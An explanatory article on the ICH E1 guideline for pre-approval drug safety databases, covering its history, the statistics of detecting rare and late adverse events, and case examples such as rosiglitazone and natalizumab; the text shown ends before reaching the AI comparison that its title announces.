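# The ICH E1 guideline: how many patients a drug is tested in before approval, and whether AI could be tested the same way

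## What the guideline asks for and where it came from

ICH E1 is an international guideline on how many people should have taken a new drug, and for how long, before a regulator decides whether to approve it. It covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that do not threaten life, such as high blood pressure or arthritis. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), then called the International Conference on Harmonisation, adopted E1 in October 1994. Drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry use the ICH to agree on common testing requirements. The guideline is about three pages long. Its best-known figures are about 1,500 people treated in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months, and 100 for a year.

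### How a drug reaches approval

A company tests a new medicine first in the laboratory and in animals, and then in people, in trials conventionally divided into three phases. Phase 1 trials test what doses the body tolerates, in a few dozen people who are often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works and help to settle the dose, usually in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company then submits the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union.

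The size of the later trials usually depends on how many patients are needed to show that the drug works. Suppose that 35% of patients improve on a placebo and the company hopes its drug will raise that to 50%. By the standard calculation, about 170 patients in each group give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if the drug really is that effective. This calculation does not take harm into account. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among the 170 people on the drug, and a single case would rarely be enough to show that the drug caused it.

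Companies therefore pool their trials to assess safety. The safety database is the combined record of everyone who took the drug before approval. Regulators measure exposure to the drug by how many people took it and for how long. The database records adverse drug events, which are unwanted medical occurrences in people taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. If a 70-year-old taking the drug in an arthritis trial has a heart attack, that is an adverse event, even though some 70-year-olds have heart attacks without taking any new drug. The background rate is how often such events occur in similar people who do not take the drug.

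ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994), the official text of E1, explains that the design of a trial affects how well a drug's effects can be separated from the background rate. A placebo group shows the background rate directly. A comparison with another active drug shows which of the two has more events, but leaves the background rate unknown. Without a concurrent comparison group, it is harder to tell whether the drug caused an event. Longer studies often lack one, as the text acknowledges, so it tends to be hardest to infer a cause from the data on late harms.

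Even a good safety database leaves much unknown. *Long-term safety of medicinal products* (2025), a concept note from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), gives the usual reasons. Trials enrol a fairly small number of selected people for a short time, and children, pregnant women, the elderly and people with other illnesses may be poorly represented. Stella Blackburn, the council's president, said at a December 2025 meeting that efficacy is usually well established when a medicine reaches the market, but many safety problems come to light only after wider and longer use (minutes in CIOMS, 2026). E1 is an attempt to set how much of this uncertainty is acceptable at approval.

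### What ICH set out to do

ICH first met in Brussels in 1990, hosted by the European industry federation, according to EFPIA's *ICH* (2020). Its founders wanted to narrow the differences between what the American, European and Japanese authorities required of a company seeking approval. FDA's *Guideline on Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the notice that introduced E1 to American readers, lists six sponsors. Three were regulators: the European Commission, the Japanese Ministry of Health and Welfare, and FDA itself. The other three were the pharmaceutical industry's associations in each region, which represented the companies that would have to pay for the trials. The World Health Organization, the Canadian health authorities and the European Free Trade Area sent observers to the steering committee. ICH became a non-profit body under Swiss law in October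 2015 (ICH, 2021). It has since grown well beyond the three regions, and by June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers.

The safety of long-term drugs was among the first subjects the sponsors took up. At Step 2 of the ICH process a draft goes out for public comment, at Step 4 ICH recommends a final text to the regulators, and at Step 5 the regulators put it into effect. E1 reached Step 2 on 27 October 1993. FDA published the draft on 1 March 1994 and invited comments until 16 May. The steering committee approved the final version at its October 1994 meeting, on the 27th according to the cover and the 26th according to the document's history table. FDA published the guideline on 1 March 1995, and it took effect that day. In the European Union, the committee then responsible for human medicines approved it in November 1994, and it came into operation in June 1995, according to EMA's *ICH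 Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995).

### The text of E1

E1 applies to drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, where long-term means chronic or repeated intermittent use for longer than six months. It therefore excludes a ten-day course of antibiotics and a treatment for advanced cancer. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) states in a footnote that E1 covers biological products within these limits as well as conventional drugs.

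Before giving any patient numbers, the introduction to E1 sets out what a development programme should be able to find. Short-term events with a cumulative incidence (the share of patients who have had the event by a given time) of about 1% over three months should be "well characterised", a phrase the drafters did not define. Events whose rate changes over a longer period may also need to be characterised, depending on their severity and their importance to the balance of risk and benefit. ICH does not expect a company to characterise, before approval, events that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

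The introduction sets no general expectation for events with frequencies between the two thresholds, 1% and 1 in 1,000. Among 1,500 people, an event at the higher threshold would produce about 15 cases, and an event at the lower one would produce one or two. A serious harm that affects one user in 2,000 is below the lower threshold, so a regulator could follow E1 faithfully and approve the drug without knowing about the harm. If a million people then took the drug, about 500 would suffer that harm.

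The rest of the document consists of eight numbered points of agreement. The first is that a common standard is worth having, though with exceptions. The second is that any such standard should be based on past experience of how adverse events occur and are discovered, the probability of detecting events of a given frequency, and practical considerations. The numbers are in the fourth, fifth and sixth points.

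| Group | Number of people | Conditions | What the number is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone given the drug | About 1,500 | Any length of treatment | No separate purpose given |
| Six-month group | 300 to 600 | Dose intended for clinical use | To see whether the more common events become more or less frequent, and to catch delayed events at rates of roughly 0.5% to 5% |
| One-year group | 100 | Dose intended for clinical use; studies that follow patients forward from a planned start | If no serious event appears, reasonable assurance that the true one-year incidence is no more than 3% |

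The groups overlap, since a patient who has taken the drug for a year has also taken it for six months, and patients in both groups count towards the 1,500. People on placebo do not count.

The importance of each of the three grounds varies from number to number. The six-month group is based mainly on experience. The drafters believed that most adverse events first occur, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment; FDA's summary specifies three to six months. E1 cites no studies for this, and its third point acknowledges that information on how adverse events relate to length of treatment is incomplete for different classes of drug and that further investigation would be useful.

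That gap matters more for the one-year group. Some adverse events, though probably uncommon, might grow worse with time, and some serious ones might appear only after six months. The number of patients needed to catch them depends on how common they are, which nobody knew in any general way. E1 says that without better information, the choice of number is "to a large extent a judgment", informed by the chance of detecting an event of a given frequency and by what is practical. The 3% figure comes from calculating what 100 patients can rule out, but that calculation cannot show that ruling out 3% is good enough. Serious harm to one patient in 50 is below that threshold, and would still be a great deal for a drug that treats a mild complaint.

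ICH gave the least justification for its largest number. It wrote that it is "anticipated" that the total, including people treated only briefly, will be about 1,500. It gave no detection target for this figure, and "anticipated" reads more like a forecast of what an ordinary development programme will produce than a requirement. The dose condition for the two longer-treated groups also doesn't apply to the total.

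The seventh point lists circumstances that call for more patients or allow fewer. It also includes a remark that showing efficacy may "occasionally" require more data than the guideline provides for. So the drafters apparently assumed that, for most long-term drugs, safety rather than efficacy would determine how many people had to take the drug.

### Differences between the regions

The guideline did not fully harmonise the regions' requirements, and its text includes the exceptions. Directly after the figure of 1,500, the sixth point states that Japan accepted 500 to 1,500 patients, depending on what was already known about the drug and its class. The reason given is that Japan required surveillance after a drug went on sale. In effect, the Japanese authorities were willing to wait until after approval to learn some things that the others wanted to know beforehand. The low end of Japan's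 range, 500 patients in all, is below the upper figure for the six-month group alone.

Under the eighth point, a company can usually apply for approval once it has data from patients treated for six months, while its one-year group is still taking the drug. In the United States and Japan, the company must submit the one-year data before approval. In the European Union it may submit them afterwards, so a European regulator could approve a drug for lifelong use before seeing results from anyone who had taken it for a year. For drugs that FDA designates as priorities, the initial application must include the one-year data. E1 gives no reason for the European allowance or the American priority rule, though the latter may exist because a faster review leaves less time for late data to come in.

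Australia, which was not one of the sponsors, adopted the European version of E1 without the eighth point. The Therapeutic Goods Administration explained in *ICH Topic E1 Population Exposure* that it must decide within time limits set by law, so companies should include all the clinical safety data needed to support registration in the initial submission.

These differences make it hard to treat 1,500 people, or 100 treated for a year before approval, as a scientifically determined threshold. The same evidence about a drug could satisfy one founding member of ICH and not another, and the members agreed to print the disagreement instead of resolving it.

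### Legal status and later history

E1 is a recommendation from ICH to regulators, not a law. FDA stated in its 1995 notice that the guideline creates no rights for anyone and does not bind the agency. FDA had issued earlier guidelines under a regulation that treated them as describing practices the agency accepted but the law did not require. FDA was rewriting that regulation when it published E1, and it issued E1 outside it. Having 1,500 patients in its database therefore does not entitle a company to approval, and FDA can approve a drug with fewer.

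Versions of the guideline differ on whether the data are required or only recommended. ICH's own version says that one-year data "must" reach the American and Japanese authorities before approval, and refers to the observation it "required". FDA replaced these words with "should" and "suggested" in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The agency's separate edition of the same month uses "should" for one-year data in general, but "must" for priority drugs, and it also keeps "required". Later readers have tended to take the stricter sense. CIOMS, for example, describes the six-month and one-year figures as the minimum requirement for approval, although the guideline's own wording is that 300 to 600 patients "should be adequate" and 100 are "acceptable".

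FDA promised in 1995 to review public comments periodically and to amend the guideline where appropriate. The 1994 text is still in force more than thirty years later. ICH marks a revised guideline with an R and a number. For example, its general guideline on clinical trials, E8, became E8(R1) when *General Considerations for Clinical Studies* (2021) replaced the 1997 version. E1 has no such mark, and EMA lists it as current on its page *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

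ICH does not appear to be revising E1, although CIOMS has called for a revision. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026), published after the assembly's June 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, names three efficacy guidelines on which working groups had reported progress. They concern pregnant and breastfeeding people, patient preferences and evidence from routine care. The assembly also heard of plans for a new way of choosing topics, according to the Swiss regulator's summary, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (Swissmedic, 2026). The assembly met again in Prague on 17 and 18 November 2026. On 19 November, ICH announced that it had adopted a revised guideline on testing how long medicines keep their quality in storage (stability testing), according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability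 testing guideline expected to be released soon*. A two-sentence notice of the Prague meeting on a trade news page, GMP Publishing's *ICH*, names the same guideline "among other things" and does not mention E1, so a decision on E1 there is unlikely but possible.

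## How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

A short calculation shows which of E1's group sizes follow from the rates of harm it names and which don't. It also shows how much less a regulator can learn from 1,500 patients when people suffer the same harm without the drug.

### The chance of seeing one case

Suppose that a drug causes a certain harm in a fraction p of the people who take it, and that nothing else causes it. Each patient has a probability of 1 − p of escaping the harm. If one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that two patients both escape is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all n patients in the safety database escape is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, which is the chance of seeing at least one case, is whatever remains:

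detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that no one in a database of 1,500 patients has it is 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or 0.22, so there is a 78% chance of at least one case. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 14%. A database of 1,000 patients has a 63% chance of containing at least one case of the 1-in-1,000 harm. Databases of that size would contain one case on average, but some would contain two or three and many would contain none.

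### When no case appears

A regulator often faces the reverse question. If nobody among n patients had the event, how common could it still be? The usual method is to find the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, as Painsky (2022) explains in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. The result is the rule of three: if no case appears among n people, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty databases of that size would have no cases.

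The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn fellow surgeons about keyhole operations. They collected published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in a large series or 12% in a small one. They recommended the rule for groups of more than 30 patients, though even with 20 it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%.

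This table gives the detection probability for five group sizes and five true rates. The right-hand column shows the rule of three result for a group with no cases.

| Patients | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit if no case appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 39% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% | 78% | 26% | 3% | 1% |
| 600 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 45% | 6% | 0.5% |
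| 1,500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78% | 14% | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 3,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 26% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

The upper limit is a worst case, not a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards and sees no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 3%, but it is probably much nearer zero. They propose a single estimate of 2/(5n), where n is the number of patients, which gives 0.4% here. Still, a clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, point out that after no events among n patients, three among another n would be quite possible.

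*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises a Bayesian objection to relying on the upper limit. Developers usually know something about a drug's risks before the first trial, for instance from related drugs, and the paper argues that analysts should combine all of this information with the trial results. Analysts who try to assume nothing can get conflicting answers. After 100 patients without an event, two standard ways of expressing ignorance give average rates of about 1% and 0.5%. The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a doctor compares a new drug, with no cases in 100 patients, with an old one known to harm 1% of users. Taking the upper limit of 3% as the new drug's risk would make it look three times as dangerous as the old one, even though it has harmed no one so far.

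### What the calculation explains in E1

The 3% limit that E1 gives for the one-year group of 100 patients is exactly the rule of three's result, 3/100, though the guideline doesn't name the rule or show how it got the figure.

For the six-month group, E1 gives a range of event rates, 0.5% to 5%, but no probability of detection. The bottom of the range matches the rule of three for 600 patients. For 300 patients the rule gives 1%, and an event at 0.5% would go unseen about 22% of the time. The top of the range must have another origin, since about 60 patients are enough for a 95% chance of seeing an event at 5%. It may reflect the group's other purpose, which is to show whether the more common events become more or less frequent. An event at 5% would produce about 15 cases among 300 patients, enough to give some idea of a trend, which one or two cases could not. But this is a reconstruction,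 and E1 does not give this reasoning.

The total of 1,500 patients is the hardest to derive. By the rule of three, it gives a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 500 patients, a rate that doesn't appear in E1. For a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance takes 3,000 patients and an 80% chance takes about 1,600. The latter is close to 1,500, but there is no sign in E1 that the total was calculated this way.

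The expectation that short-term events at about 1% will be "well characterised" fits the numbers somewhat better. Fifteen cases among 1,500 patients would put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%, with 95% confidence. But some of the 1,500 took the drug too briefly to reveal a three-month rate. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, think "well characterised" must mean more than noticing that an event occurred, but often less than finding a statistically significant difference from a control group.

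A simpler explanation for 1,500 is that the drafters of E1 may just have been describing what companies already did. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey by Rawlins and Jefferys of British licence applications from 1987 to 1989. In the successful applications, the median number of people who had taken the new drug was 1,480.

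Duijnhoven and colleagues also remark that E1 gives no reasons for choosing 300 and 100 patients. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, go further and say it gives no rationale, calculations or explanation for any of its thresholds. This is a little too strong, because E1 does state what rate of harm can be ruled out if none is seen in 100 patients, and what range of rates the six-month group should cover. The criticism fully applies only to the total of 1,500. Statisticians outside ICH had apparently not pressed for a fuller justification. O'Neill (1995), in *Statistical Concepts in the Planning and Evaluation of Drug Safety*, noted that the statistical community had so far given the draft no attention.

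### Why one case is rarely enough

The detection probability is the chance that a case occurs. The chance that anyone recognises it as a side effect is much lower. If one patient in a trial develops kidney failure, the investigators will look for other explanations and will often find one, but three similar cases are harder to dismiss.

If each of n patients has a small chance p of an event, the number of cases closely follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number, np. The chance of seeing two cases or fewer is e^(−np) × (1 + np + (np)²/2). This falls to 5% when np is about 6.3, so a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases requires about 6.3/p patients, about twice as many as the same chance of seeing at least one.

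| Cases wanted | Patients needed for a 95% chance | Patients needed at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Chance among 1,500 patients at a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.0/p | 3,000 | 78% |
| At least 2 | 4.7/p | 4,700 | 44% |
| At least 3 | 6.3/p | 6,300 | 19% |

A database that meets E1 would therefore probably contain at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients, but probably not three. Researchers need still more patients to measure a harm's rate. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* is the protocol for a study of a herbal injection already in use. An earlier study had found adverse reactions in 0.079% of patients, so by the rule of three about 3,800 people would give a 95% chance of seeing one. The investigators chose to enrol 20,000, which would produce about 16 cases at that rate, because they wanted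 to estimate the rate more precisely and try to identify risk factors.

The number of cases needed to raise concern about a drug also depends on how rare the event is. Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, related conditions in which the skin blisters and peels away, affect around six people in a million each year, according to figures that Beasley and Tamura collected. If 1,500 people took a new drug for a year, the chance of even one case at that background rate would be about 1%. A single case would therefore be a serious warning, particularly if the patient was taking no other drugs.

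Some severe harms also have a milder, more common warning sign. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) says that most drugs withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or a transplant in no more than about 1 user in 10,000. Applications typically cover 1,000 to 3,000 people, so these severe cases seldom appear before approval. FDA therefore looks for patients whose blood tests show, with no other explanation, both injured liver cells and a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes. About one in ten such patients dies or needs a transplant.

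A drug that destroys the liver of 1 user in 10,000 should therefore produce this warning sign in about 1 in 1,000, and a database of 1,500 patients has a 78% chance of including at least one case. The FDA regards one case as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe liver injury. Trials of the blood-pressure drug dilevalol produced two cases among about 1,000 people. The agency did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, later found fatal liver injury. This method works only if doctors already know what the warning sign looks like.

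### Harms that also occur without the drug

The calculations so far assume that only the drug causes the harm. Heart attacks, strokes, depression and cancer also occur in people who don't take the drug, so investigators need a control group to find out whether the drug increases the number of cases.

Even if a harm never occurs without the drug, a trial with equal drug and placebo groups needs at least six cases to show a statistically significant difference. If the drug did not cause the harm, each case would be equally likely to fall in either group. Five cases would all fall in the same group about 6% of the time, which misses the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Six would do so about 3% of the time. If the drug harms 1 in 1,000 patients, it takes 6,000 patients on the drug to produce six cases on average. Beasley and Tamura calculate that 7,905 patients in each group would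 give an 80% chance of a significant result.

When the event has a background rate, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate without the drug and p₁ the rate with it. 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of passing it at 80% if the difference is real. The bracket measures how much the two rates will vary by chance. The denominator matters most because it squares the difference between the two rates, so halving the excess risk roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

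Duijnhoven and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 pooled analysis by Nissen and Wolski found heart attacks in about 36 per 10,000 patients in the control groups, and an odds ratio of 1.43 for those on rosiglitazone. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so:

- Without the drug, p₀ is 0.0036 and the odds are 0.0036/0.9964, or 0.003613.
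- With the drug, the odds are 1.43 × 0.003613, or 0.005167, which makes p₁ about 0.00514.
- The difference is 0.00154, or about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients.
- The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0087 / 0.00154², or about 28,800 patients in each group.

A standard correction for cases coming in whole numbers raises this to about 30,000 per group, the figure Duijnhoven and colleagues give. The whole trial would therefore need 60,000 people. A trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo would have between five and eight heart attacks in each group on average, and only about a one in ten chance of showing a significant difference. Yet if a million people took the drug, there would be about 1,500 extra heart attacks.

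Pooling many trials did not settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. European regulators suspended the drug and FDA restricted it, but Beasley and Tamura describe weaknesses in the 2007 analysis. It compared ratios, which can't be calculated for a trial in which nobody has a heart attack, so it left out 10 of the 48 available trials. Tian and colleagues reanalysed all 48 using the difference between the rates. They estimated an excess of 0.18 percentage points, about the same as in the worked example, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.38. Because that interval includes zero, they could not rule out chance as the explanation, whereas the 2007 analysis had found chance unlikely.

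Large increases in risk take far fewer patients to detect. For an event with a background rate of 1 in 1,000, Duijnhoven and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 23,500 patients per group if the drug doubles the risk, but only about 1,060 if it multiplies the risk by ten. So a programme of the size expected under E1, with an equally large control group, could detect a tenfold increase in such an event but would very probably miss a doubling.

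Showing that a drug does not raise a risk takes even more people. No trial can rule out every increase, so the investigators have to choose how large an increase they could tolerate. Beasley and Tamura calculate that a trial would need about 228,000 patients in each group to rule out an increase of 30% or more in an event with a background rate of 1 in 1,000.

The groups that investigators can compare directly are often much smaller than the total number of patients exposed to the drug. For olanzapine's first use, in psychosis, Beasley and Tamura count 248 patients on the drug and 118 on placebo.

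### Many possible harms at once

The rule of three applies to a single harm named in advance. A regulator reviewing a new drug wants to know about liver failure, seizures, blindness, blood clots and many other harms, including some that nobody has thought of. Each has a small chance of going unseen by luck, so the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of harms.

Suppose there are M possible harms. If one of them has a true rate u, the chance that it never appears among n patients is about e^(−nu). The chance of missing at least one of M such harms is at most M times as large. Setting M × e^(−nu) equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives a limit that covers all of them together:

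u = ln(M/0.05)/n

With M equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule of three. If none of 100 possible harms has appeared in 1,500 patients, the limit is ln(2,000)/1,500, or about 0.5%. Any one of the hundred could affect up to 1 user in 200, whereas the limit for a single harm named in advance would be 1 in 500. Bringing the limit for all 100 harms back to 1 in 500 would take about 3,800 patients. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of possible harms, it rises slowly, and with 1,000 possible harms it would be about 0.7%.

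*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) investigates how far this formula can be improved. The formula is cautious because it allows for all M harms being unseen, when some will usually have appeared. Replacing M with K, the number of harms still unseen, is not valid, because the choice of which harms to consider then depends on the data. The paper offers a tighter limit that uses the pattern of events in the data, and proves that no method valid in all circumstances can in general do better than the order of ln(K/0.05)/n. If the list of possible harms is infinite, the number of patients alone cannot give a useful limit.

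Painsky had earlier found a limit that does not grow with the number of possibilities, but for data in which each case belongs to only one type. One of his examples is a set of 58 new cancers among young Māori women in New Zealand, which the health ministry sorted using a list of 75 types, 37 of which appeared. The types' shares must add up to 100%, so no more than 20 types can each make up 5% of the total. More than 20 kinds of adverse event can each affect 5% of patients, because one patient can have a rash, a seizure and a blood clot.

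Read literally, E1's sentence about the one-year group avoids the problem, because it refers to 100 patients who have "no serious" event of any kind. All serious events then form a single category, and 3% is a correct upper limit on the rate of the whole category and of each event in it. But any hospital admission counts as a serious event, and among 100 elderly people with arthritis, at least one will probably be admitted within a year. The regulator then has to consider harms one at a time, and the 3% limit no longer covers all of them together.

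### What the calculations assume

All of these formulas treat patients as independent. That assumption fails if patients at one hospital receive a faulty batch of the drug, or share a doctor who tends to overlook a symptom. Suppose 1,500 patients come from 30 hospitals, with 50 patients each. Even a weak correlation of 0.02 between patients at the same hospital would reduce the information to about what 760 independent patients provide. If no patient had the harm, the upper limit on its rate would rise from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 250.

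The formulas also assume that investigators record every case. If they record only two in three, a trial of 1,500 patients is no more likely to reveal a rare harm than a fully recorded trial of 1,000. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, notes that trial reports sometimes leave out events that affected fewer than 2% of patients, or even 5%, although the investigators had collected them. This probably matters more to doctors who rely on published articles than to a regulator with access to the full database. But wrong diagnoses can still mislead a regulator. Beasley and Tamura point out that the doctor who first reports a serious event may give it a diagnosis that an expert committee would later reject.

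Adding patients does not help if the people in the trials differ from those who will later take the drug. Imagine that 5% of future users have a kidney disease, and that the drug harms 1 in 50 of them and nobody else. Among all users the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the trials exclude people with kidney disease, no case will appear however many people take part. The upper limit given by the rule of three will keep falling as participants are added, while the risk to future users stays at 1 in 1,000. In this example doctors could at least warn patients with kidney disease, but for severe liver injury, according to FDA's 2009 guidance, no genetic or other characteristic had been found that reliably predicted who was susceptible.

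The formulas also don't account for how long each patient was treated. A patient who took one tablet and a patient who took the drug for a year each add one to n, but a harm that takes eight months to develop could appear only in the second.

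## Why some patients are followed for six months and a year

A head count treats a patient who took a single tablet the same as one who took the drug for a year. Researchers can instead add up the time patients spent on the drug, measured in patient-years. One patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each. This makes trials of different lengths easier to compare, but it can hide late harms almost as much as a head count does.

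### Patients and patient-years

If 1,200 people take a drug for one month, they contribute 100 patient-years, as do 100 people who take it for a year. If the drug begins to damage the kidneys in the ninth month, the larger group will not show it, because everyone in it stopped after one month, but the smaller group might. The larger group is far more useful for detecting an allergic reaction to the first dose. If 1 patient in 500 has such a reaction, there is a 91% chance of at least one case among 1,200 people and only an 18% chance among 100.

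Using a rate per patient-year assumes that the risk is the same in every month of treatment. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the agency's advice to companies on collecting safety data, suggests other methods where this assumption is doubtful. One is the life table, which divides treatment into intervals and compares the new cases in each interval with the number of patients still under observation then.

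Imagine a programme in which 1,100 people take a drug for one month, 300 for six months and 100 for a year. Three of the last 100 develop kidney failure between months nine and twelve. The risk looks very different depending on the denominator:

- Three cases among all 1,500 patients is 0.2%.
- The programme adds up to about 342 patient-years, so the rate is 0.9 cases per 100 patient-years.
- Only 100 people took the drug during the last three months, and three of them had kidney failure, which is 3%.

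Someone about to start a year's treatment needs the 3% figure. It is a rough estimate, because three cases among 100 patients are compatible with a true risk from 0.6% to 8.5%.

In its 2005 advice, the FDA is stricter than E1 about who counts toward the total of 1,500. It recommends counting only people who took more than one dose, because liver damage and blood disorders tend not to appear after a single dose or a very short course.

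### When adverse events appear

The six-month group rests on the drafters' belief that most adverse events begin early, for which E1 refers only to "available information".

The timing of some known reactions partly supports the belief. Angioedema, a sudden swelling beneath the skin, usually starts within hours of taking the drug. Liver injury caused by an immune reaction can appear within one to eight weeks. Interferons, which doctors use to treat some viral infections and multiple sclerosis, cause flu-like symptoms that are worst at the start of treatment and then become less frequent. But the timing of a reaction can vary by drug. ACE inhibitors, a common treatment for high blood pressure, can cause angioedema after several months, and some forms of drug-induced liver injury take up to a year to appear. This is probably why E1 called for more research on timing in each class of drug.

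The worst adverse events may begin late even if most begin early. Headaches, nausea and rashes are so common that they would make up most of any count, so a drug could cause 95% of its adverse events in the first three months and all of its cancers after that.

Events can also become less frequent without the drug becoming safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are prone to a rash, each has a 50% chance of getting it in any month of treatment, and everyone who gets it stops taking the drug. About 25 patients will get the rash in the first month, 12 or 13 in the second and six in the third. The risk to a susceptible patient who is still taking the drug has not changed, but few such patients are left. FDA's 2005 advice calls this the depletion of susceptibles, and lists other possible reasons for a falling rate, including lower doses, treatment of the symptoms and less diligent reporting. E1's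 six-month group may therefore show that an event has become less common without showing why.

### Patients who stop early

Suppose a drug harms 1% of patients, always between months nine and twelve. If 100 patients are followed for a year, the detection formula gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, but only about an 8% chance of seeing at least three.

These chances fall when patients leave the study. If 100 people start treatment and 30 leave before month nine, the chance of seeing a case falls from 63% to 51%. If no case appears among the remaining 70, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.3% instead of 3%. If half leave, the chance of seeing a case falls to 39%.

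E1 guards against part of this problem by counting only patients who have taken the drug for at least a year. A company that expects to lose 30% of its patients must therefore start with about 143 to finish with 100. But starting with more patients restores the 63% chance of seeing a case only if the patients who leave are no more likely to be harmed than those who stay. If half of the patients who would have been harmed feel tired in month three and stop taking the drug, the rate among those who remain is about 0.5%, and the chance of seeing a case among 100 who complete the year is 39%.

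For this reason, FDA urges companies to find out why each patient left the trial. An entry such as "withdrew consent" or "lost to follow-up" could hide a stroke. If a patient leaves because of a serious safety problem, the agency also wants investigators to keep following them until the problem resolves or stabilises.

Unequal dropout rates can also distort a comparison. Patients on placebo may leave sooner because they feel no benefit, which gives investigators less time to observe their heart attacks and infections. The drug group will then have more recorded events simply because its patients stayed longer. Comparing events per patient-year helps if the risk is fairly steady over time.

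### How harm comes late

Late harms have little in common biologically, and CIOMS lists about a dozen mechanisms. It also notes that the term "long-term adverse reaction" has no official definition. People use it for harm that follows prolonged use, appears years after exposure, lasts for months or years, or begins when a patient stops the drug.

Some drugs build up in the body. Amiodarone, which treats irregular heart rhythms, accumulates in the lungs over months or years of daily use and can scar them. Other drugs, such as the multiple sclerosis treatment natalizumab, weaken the immune system, so that a virus the patient has carried harmlessly since childhood can become active. Drugs can also cause cancer. Some cancer treatments do this by damaging the DNA of healthy cells.

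How a drug causes harm affects what kind of study could reveal it. A study can detect lung damage from amiodarone only if patients keep taking the drug. A cancer caused by a drug may appear long after the patient stops taking it, so investigators could miss it even if every patient completed the treatment.

### Natalizumab: a rare harm that grew with treatment

In multiple sclerosis, immune cells attack the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. The antibody natalizumab blocks a molecule these cells need to enter the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 through an accelerated procedure, based on one-year results from two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, according to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*.

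Keeping immune cells out of the brain also leaves it less protected against the JC virus, which 50% to 90% of adults carry without symptoms. If the virus becomes active in the brain, it can destroy the cells that make the nerves' insulation. This disease is called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, or PML. About a quarter to a third of natalizumab patients who develop PML die, and survivors can have lasting disabilities.

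*Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that three cases had come to light by February 2005, two in patients with multiple sclerosis and one in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Both multiple sclerosis patients were in the same ongoing trial, one of those that had supported approval. The manufacturer suspended sales and trials three months after approval. FDA allowed the drug back on the market in June 2006 with stronger warnings, after checks on previously treated patients found no further cases.

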